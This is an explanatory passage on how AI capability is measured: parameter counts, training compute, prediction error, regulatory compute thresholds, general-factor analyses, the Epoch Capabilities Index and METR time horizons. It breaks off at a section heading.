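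Two very small networks showed a striking mismatch between size and scores in 2025, when they competed with large language models on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles designed to be easy for people. The paper on the smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model, won first prize for papers in that year's ARC competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The table shows scores on the public puzzles, taken from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). The language models in it are now well out of date.

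| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |

DeepSeek R1 has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model but scored only about a third as high on the first set. Grok 4 scored much higher than both, so size wasn't irrelevant, but ranking these models by parameter count gives the wrong order.

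The small network makes up for its size partly by using the same parameters many times, which a parameter count doesn't reflect. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers. In each cycle it updates the working numbers six times and then uses them to revise the draft. Each of these seven steps passes through the network's two layers. Three cycles make a round, and there are up to 16 rounds, so one answer can involve 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers of calculation.

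The small networks also had a training advantage in this comparison. They had trained on the example grids of the puzzles used to test them, though not on the answers, while the language models saw the examples only in their prompts. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, an impressive result for its size. But the model identified each puzzle by a code number learnt in training, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle it hadn't trained on. When the testers left out 560 other puzzles and trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, its score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 per cent, so most of its success came from learning those particular puzzles.

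The Tiny Recursive Model has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it solved nothing when given a blank or random code. Its skill is also narrow in other ways. A version without the attention mechanism used in transformers solved 87.4 per cent of a set of hard sudokus but none of a set of mazes. Doubling the number of layers while keeping computation about the same lowered the sudoku score to 79.5 per cent, probably because the larger network overfitted its 1,000 training puzzles. Even within one design, adding parameters can reduce performance if there is too little data.

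### Training compute

Training compute combines the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from. For a transformer with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, a common approximation of the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* is the number of active parameters.

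DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so its training took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total number of parameters instead would give 6 × 10²⁵, 18 times too high.

Within one family of models, more training compute does go with more capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single capability score based on its results on up to 38 benchmarks. They then fitted the equation

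$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

to three generations of Meta's Llama models. Here *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the training method, including the data. The relationship was close to a straight line within each generation, though there were only four models in each. The slope *k* was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Ten times as much compute therefore added 0.46 points in Llama 2 but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about one point apart.

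*b* also differs between families, so equal compute doesn't imply equal capability. Better algorithms or better data can produce a more capable model with the same compute. For example, training a model on random characters would take as many operations as training it on textbooks.

The formula also omits some of the computation developers now use to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Writing an attempt takes about 2*N* operations per token before any learning starts, and the developer may discard most attempts. For a distilled model, the formula leaves out the computation used to train its teacher, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis of compute.

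These measures also leave out the computation a model uses when answering. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely with its reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest chat model, scored 2.09, while the much smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 2.29 at its highest reasoning setting. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training compute and answering compute, each with its own weight. That would be an improvement, but the weights probably differ from task to task, and the user often decides how long a model reasons.

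### How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Ho and colleagues used the same equation to estimate progress in training methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

If training a model took 10²⁵ operations one year, training an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ the next year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after.

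The figure of six is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The slope from Llama 2 gives a fourfold fall each year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which may be false.

Part of the apparent saving may come from developers shifting compute from training to answering. Every model that set a new record on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which does much more computation when it answers. If a model reaches the same score with less training but more computation per answer, the estimate includes only the reduction in training.

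### Prediction error

Prediction error is closer to behaviour than parameter count or training compute, because it measures how well a model does something. During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of two bits. Averaging these losses over a passage gives the loss per token.

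Average prediction error per token can't be compared across models with different tokenizers, because longer tokens are harder to predict and the same text contains fewer of them. For example, two models may split the same 1,000-byte passage (1,000 letters, spaces and punctuation marks in plain English) into different numbers of tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
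| Loss per token (bits) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Loss for the whole passage (bits) | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B predicts the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes corrects for this, because the passage has the same number of bytes however a tokenizer splits it. Most software reports loss with natural logarithms. If *L* is that loss per token, then

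$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Two models' scores in bits per byte are comparable only if both are tested on the same text. A Russian letter usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so 0.5 bits per byte doesn't mean the same thing in each language. Contamination also lowers the figure, since a model predicts a passage it has memorised almost perfectly. Measuring error per byte also doesn't help once developers have trained a model to be a useful assistant, because that training can make it worse at predicting ordinary web pages while making it better at nearly everything people want from it.

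Bits per byte doesn't apply to systems that don't model text. Neither a crow nor the Tiny Recursive Model, which outputs a coloured grid, assigns probabilities to sentences. Image models have a similar measure, bits per pixel, but it can't be converted to bits per byte. People can predict text, but they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had them guess the next token of web text in 2022. Few would conclude that this model had more general capability than a person, because it was trained entirely on next-token prediction, which people rarely practise.

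### Laws that use compute thresholds

Lawmakers have chosen training compute from among the three quantities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must test it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this threshold unchanged. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes.

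The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, as AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies* reports. It counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's legislature passed a bill with the same compute threshold, but it also covered smaller models distilled from large ones (Future of Privacy Forum,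 2025). In December 2025, the governor signed an amended version closer to California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills often combine a compute threshold with a cost or revenue test, which exempts smaller companies.

None of these thresholds counts computation at the time of use, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can be justified even if compute is an inaccurate measure of capability. Developers can calculate training compute from their plans before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a finished model, and its result may change with the scaffold. Regulators also can't test everything. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A rule that is easy to apply and helps them decide where to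 look first is useful even if it makes mistakes, as long as someone checks its results.

Placing a dangerous model below the compute threshold is a worse mistake than placing a harmless one above it. The harmless model's provider has to do some extra work and can contest the classification, but the dangerous model may get no scrutiny unless the Commission happens to notice it. A strong model can fall below the threshold, as DeepSeek R1 did. It was among the best open-weight models of its time, although its base model used about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption and the reinforcement learning added comparatively little. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a leading model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers.

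A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate with time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise at that rate, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall to about a sixth of its value each year, if Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right. After one year the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 24, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. The Commission can revise its threshold, but it first has to decide which purpose the threshold serves.

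The filter also relies on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

The defence therefore holds best for large models that developers train from scratch, because new abilities often appear in these first. It is weak for distilled models and for models that do most of their computation when they answer, and both kinds have become common. The Commission could estimate how many capable models its threshold misses by testing a small random sample of models below it every year. If several were as capable as models above the threshold, the Commission would have evidence for lowering it or adding a short capability test.

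## Statistical scales built from many tests

Researchers can check a proxy such as neuron count or training compute only against tests, and no single test covers general capability. But scores on different tests tend to be correlated. People with large vocabularies are usually better than average at arithmetic, and language models that write good code usually do well on science questions. If one underlying quantity influenced all these scores, a large enough set of tests might measure it.

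### How correlations produce a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed a single unobserved variable, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in many sets of tests and many populations.

A common way to reduce such scores to one number is principal component analysis. It first converts each score into a distance from that test's average, so that a hard test and an easy one count equally. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to the next. This sum is the first principal component. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, and *r* is positive, the first component's share of the total variance is

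$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 give a share of 55 per cent, while ten unrelated tests would give 10 per cent. Krakauer puts the usual figure for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent. The share also depends on the number of tests, so four tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 62.5 per cent.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. With either method, researchers say there is a general factor when one dimension dominates and every test has a positive weight on it.

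A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests share about 25 of the 50 abilities that each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, the first component would explain about 55 per cent of the variance, which is well within the human range.

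Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson accepted the pattern but denied that a single capacity causes it. Some newer theories also explain the pattern without a single capacity, including one in which separate abilities help each other to develop.

Both methods analyse differences between test-takers, so a general factor describes a population and can't be found in a single mind. If everyone in a population had the same abilities, however high, there would be no general factor, because no one would score higher than anyone else. The ADeLe Team, which produced the separate ability scores of Zhou and colleagues, points out that an ability can also go undetected because every model of a generation has it or every model lacks it. Nearly all current language models can read English, for example,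 so reading would not show up as a factor among them, though it would if the sample also included animals that can't read.

### The evidence from animals

In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks with different sensory and physical demands. Mice that learnt one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. With five tasks, that corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2. Mice that explored more also tended to learn faster, so the factor may partly reflect temperament. Apes' scores on the Primate Cognition Test Battery may likewise partly reflect boldness.

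Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed research of this kind in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They considered the results for rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted more evidence that the statistical factor measured it, especially in primates. Critics replied in commentaries printed with the article. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, for example, objected to treating *g*, which describes differences between individuals, as a general mechanism inside each animal.

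Reader and colleagues found a general factor in primates by comparing species, not individuals, so it doesn't show that a chimpanzee that is good with tools will also be good at learning from others. The reanalysis of the Primate Cognition Test Battery compared individuals and found a separate spatial ability. The animal evidence therefore supports modest correlations within some species and a stronger pattern across primate species, but it doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

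### One factor, two or three in AI models

Benchmarks for language models correlate with each other more strongly than most animal tests do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. The ADeLe Team cite two from 2023, one that found a single general factor and another that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). They attribute such conflicts to changes in the models available and to benchmarks that cover too few abilities. In a later study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence,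 because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2, from 2019, would score lower than a 2025 model on almost any test, just as a five-year-old would score lower than an adult. Krakauer measured this effect with 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and for 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the upward trend in scores with release date.

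Krakauer also looked for changes over time, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component (%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64 |

Krakauer's explanation is that models improved at everything together while developers were mainly making them larger, and began to specialise once some developers trained them to reason at length. The last row is very weak evidence for this. The scores of four models can vary in only three independent directions, so the first component would average about 60 per cent even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is more credible, but it is also based on only 15 models.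 When Krakauer added models one at a time without removing earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90 per cent.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This pattern comes mostly from the arithmetic rather than from specialisation. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so after the subtraction each model's five remainders add up to about zero. A model with a surplus on one benchmark must have a deficit on others, and the correlations among the five remainders would average about −0.25 even if no model had specialised. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with PhD-level science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

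### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only just larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but comparatively bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

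Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

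This is Thomson's argument, except that the explanation is a company's budget rather than overlapping abilities. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of task and see which others improve. Benchmark scores for finished models can't replace that experiment, because outsiders seldom know what developers trained the models to do.

### A test of six structures

Principal component analysis always produces a first component. Confirmatory factor analysis is stricter, because researchers state in advance which factors each question depends on and then check whether the predicted correlations match the real ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare six possible factor structures, with data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks.

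| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate factor for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

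Misfit is the mismatch between predicted and actual correlations, so lower is better. Prediction measures how well a structure separates right answers from wrong ones in data the researchers held back, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last structure fits best but predicts badly, a sign that it fits chance patterns in the data. The fifth does well on both measures, and Hardy and colleagues used it for the rest of their analysis.

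The result favours a general factor, but each benchmark also measures something of its own. Six unrelated factors predict just as well, so the case for a general factor depends on the correlations between benchmarks rather than on prediction.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because many entries are modified copies of a few base models. It is a little like testing 4,000 people from a handful of families. Hardy and colleagues found that who had submitted a model explained about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did. Some questions also remained correlated under every factor structure they tried, so none of those structures fully accounted for the answers.

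### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single factor and turns it into a scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Its mathematics comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The method estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The ECI treats each whole benchmark as one question with partial marks.

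Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C-D)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope *α* determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

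Suppose two models score 88 and 27 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because 1/(1 + *e*⁻²) is about 0.88. The second is 1 unit below it, because 1/(1 + *e*¹) is about 0.27. The models are therefore 3 units apart.

The same scores imply a larger gap between two models on a benchmark with a gentler slope. On Epoch AI's scale, the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Two models that scored 88 and 27 per cent would be about 14 points apart on the scale if the benchmark were ARC-AGI, and about 37 points apart if it were WeirdML.

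Overlapping benchmarks allow the index to compare models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark. In this example, both slopes are 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark (%) | Hard benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | – |
| Y | 88 | 27 |
| Z | – | 73 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, model X is at 0 and Y is at 2. Y's score on the hard benchmark puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Z scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4. The formula predicts that Z would score 98 per cent on the easy benchmark and that X would score 5 per cent on the hard one.

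Real scores contain errors, and the slopes are unknown too, so each link needs several models. Ho and colleagues' published version of this method used 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Scores near 0 or 100 are weak evidence of a model's position, because the curve is almost flat there.

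The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchor models therefore have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model reflects uncertainty about its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's figures from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 161.7, too close to Claude Fable 5's to show which model was more capable.

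Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. Even so, that number explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions fit the pattern of Claudiness, since Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one involving images.

The index also has a hidden weighting problem, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. Adding new models and benchmarks can also change an old model's ECI, even if nobody has retested that model.

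### Whether the curve creates the intervals

Many people want to use the index to measure how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The comparison is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

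*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the equal intervals come from the assumed curve and not from the models. The table shows how the sizes of three improvements on one benchmark change if a straight line replaces the logistic curve. In both columns, the first improvement is one unit.

| Improvement in score (%) | Logistic curve | Straight line |
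|---|---|---|
| 50 to 73 | 1 | 1 |
| 73 to 88 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88 to 95 | 1 | 0.31 |

A model that made these improvements in three successive years would be progressing steadily on the logistic curve but slowing down on the straight line. The scores alone are not enough to determine which is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve.

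The choice of curve matters less with many overlapping benchmarks than it does in this table, because a model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of another. Lewis thinks most reasonable curves would leave the broad picture unchanged and alter only the smaller gaps. The more serious problem is that the index gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, varying only the position and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all follow that shape.

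Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Suppose someone replaces every capability *C* with *e*^*C* and stretches each benchmark's curve to match. Four models at 0, 1, 2 and 3 move to about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, but every predicted score stays the same. Progress that looked steady now looks like it is accelerating, and no benchmark result could rule out either description.

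Data can sometimes favour one curve over another. Chess organisations rate players with a similar formula, called Elo. Lewis recounts that they replaced the normal curve with the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But this evidence came from extreme mismatches, and the equivalent benchmark scores, those near 0 and 100 per cent, are the least informative.

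Lewis also suggests that new benchmarks may have produced part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. The new benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the meaning of "general capability" shifted towards what the newest models do best, models would seem to be improving faster. But the same slopes could occur if models really had improved faster and the new benchmarks were better at telling them apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the trend with a separate mathematics index and with time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. Lewis thinks both could contain the same distortion.

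Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On this view, a change in the slope of the trend shows that progress has become faster or slower. The *FAQ* adds that a single ECI value is meaningless without others to compare it with, and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

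This defence is right that people can agree to use the logistic curve, as they agreed on the metre, and that the resulting index orders models sensibly and predicts many of their scores. But whether equal steps are equally impressive depends on people's judgement, and there is some evidence that they are not. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggested that steady releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Either could be true. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the steps depend on the assumed curve, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

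Epoch AI could make its claims about acceleration more convincing by calculating the trend with several curves, including some that vary between benchmarks, and publishing the full range of results. An acceleration that appeared with every curve would be hard to attribute to the logistic curve, but it would still only be an acceleration in benchmark performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* mentions a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the organization's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI.

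### Adding people to the index

The ECI had no human baseline when Epoch AI launched it, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges. In 2026, other researchers tried to add humans by treating nine tiers of people as if each were a model. The tiers ranged from the average human to committees of experts in a field, and included two for high-school students.

A single axis can't fit the scores of both people and models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Every curve in the ECI rises with capability, so if a person beats a model on the puzzles, the formula must give the person a higher *C* and predict that the person will also beat the model on the science questions. Changing the benchmarks' difficulties or slopes can't prevent this. The researchers' one-axis version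 therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which made the calculation possible but removed the tests on which people had the advantage.

Their next version, from August 2026, gave each person or model four abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄. In symbols, the expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = f + (1-f)\,\sigma(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+a_3\theta_3+a_4\theta_4-d)$$

Each weight *a* shows how much the benchmark depends on one ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *f* is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. Under this formula, a person can beat a model on one benchmark and lose to it on another. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another, which may be unrealistic for tasks that need both. The researchers tried a version in which a task required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

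The researchers named the four axes after looking at which benchmarks depended most heavily on each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above the average human, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics | Above every human tier |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long programming tasks and freelance work | About level with a skilled generalist |
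| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown |

These placements describe the models of August 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. On the last axis, people seem to be ahead only because nobody had run the relevant benchmarks on any model released after mid-2024. On a chemistry benchmark in the second axis, the best model scored 81 per cent and experts scored 43. The researchers attribute such gaps to the models' breadth of recall across a whole field, and don't regard them as evidence that models are better at doing science.

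The larger problem is a shortage of data. Only 6 per cent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score. The average test-taker had about six scores, from which the model had to estimate four abilities. Many different sets of abilities explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different axes.

To get a stable answer, the researchers added two assumptions. The first ranked some of the human tiers in advance. For example, experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists on all four abilities, and a committee had to be at least as good as one of its members. The second made it more likely, but not certain, that each new release in a family of models would improve on the last. The runs still produced different axes with only the first assumption, but produced matching axes when the second was added.

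The first assumption is reasonable for science questions but doubtful elsewhere. A chemist may be no better than other educated people at coloured-grid puzzles. If the data include no tests of experts on such puzzles, the result depends partly on the assumption.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. On the agentic axis, these four runs placed people so much lower that AI was about to overtake every human tier. On Fluid Intelligence, they placed the best models below the average human instead of above. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the majority result.

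The four-axis model predicted held-back scores far better than a one-axis version, which is good evidence that one axis is too few. This result is much weaker evidence about where people stand on each of the four axes. Testing more people on the same benchmarks as the AI models would remedy that.

### Why two general factors do not make one scale

Human test scores have a general factor, and so do the scores of language models, but the two factors need not measure the same thing, as a small example shows.

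| Test-taker | Puzzles (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 100 | 40 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 100 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the people and among the models, so one factor explains all the variation within each group. But across all six test-takers the correlation is −0.86. In a principal component analysis of the whole table, the first component would account for 93 per cent of the variance, but its weights on the two tests would have opposite signs. It would measure how much a test-taker resembles a person rather than a model.

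The general factors for people and for models each summarise how members of that group differ from one another, but the two groups may differ in ways that neither factor captures. The factors could form one scale only if the tests were measurement invariant, meaning that a person and a model with the same level of ability would be expected to get the same score on each test. Correlations within each group can't establish this. Similarly, finding a general factor in mice and another in chimpanzees wouldn't show how much cleverer a chimpanzee is than a mouse.

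How separate people and AI models look depends on the choice of tests. Lewis expects a general factor to be weaker if models take human IQ tests, or if people take benchmarks designed for models, because each set of tests suits the group it was made for. People tend to describe AI's abilities as uneven because they take their own as the standard. Lewis illustrates this with an imaginary bat scientist who admires human vision but finds human biosonar atrocious.

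Linking the groups through shared benchmarks, as the ECI does for models, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person scores 88 per cent on a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 1, and a model scores 27. The formula puts the person 3 units above the model. If their scores are reversed on a science benchmark with the same slope, it puts the person 3 units below. The link between models X and Z worked because Y could be treated as having the same capability on both benchmarks. If the person and the model are on one scale, adding puzzles will raise the person's position relative to the model, and adding science questions will lower it.

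## Scales defined by the demands of tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, so the estimate can shift when new models take the tests. High-jump officials, by contrast, measure the bar with a tape, so its height doesn't depend on who jumps. If testers could measure task difficulty in a similar way, they could place any system at the level where it succeeds half the time. Researchers have tried three measures: how long a task takes a skilled person, how much it demands of particular abilities, and how many people in the world could do it.

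### Human working time

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the figure describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

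METR assumes that the probability of success follows the same S-shaped curve *σ* as in Epoch AI's index:

$$P = \sigma(\alpha(\log h - \log t))$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and *α* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *P* is one half. If *α* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are *h*/*t*. A model with a horizon of 4 hours would then complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 4). Claude Opus 4.6 had a much gentler curve in March 2026, with a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of only a little over one hour.

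The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has to be a coherent piece of work, so METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Without that rule, a calculator would have a one-year horizon if it did sums that would take a person a year.

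METR times professionals who have an average of about five years' relevant experience. When several of them complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For example, times of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours.

### How accurate the clock is

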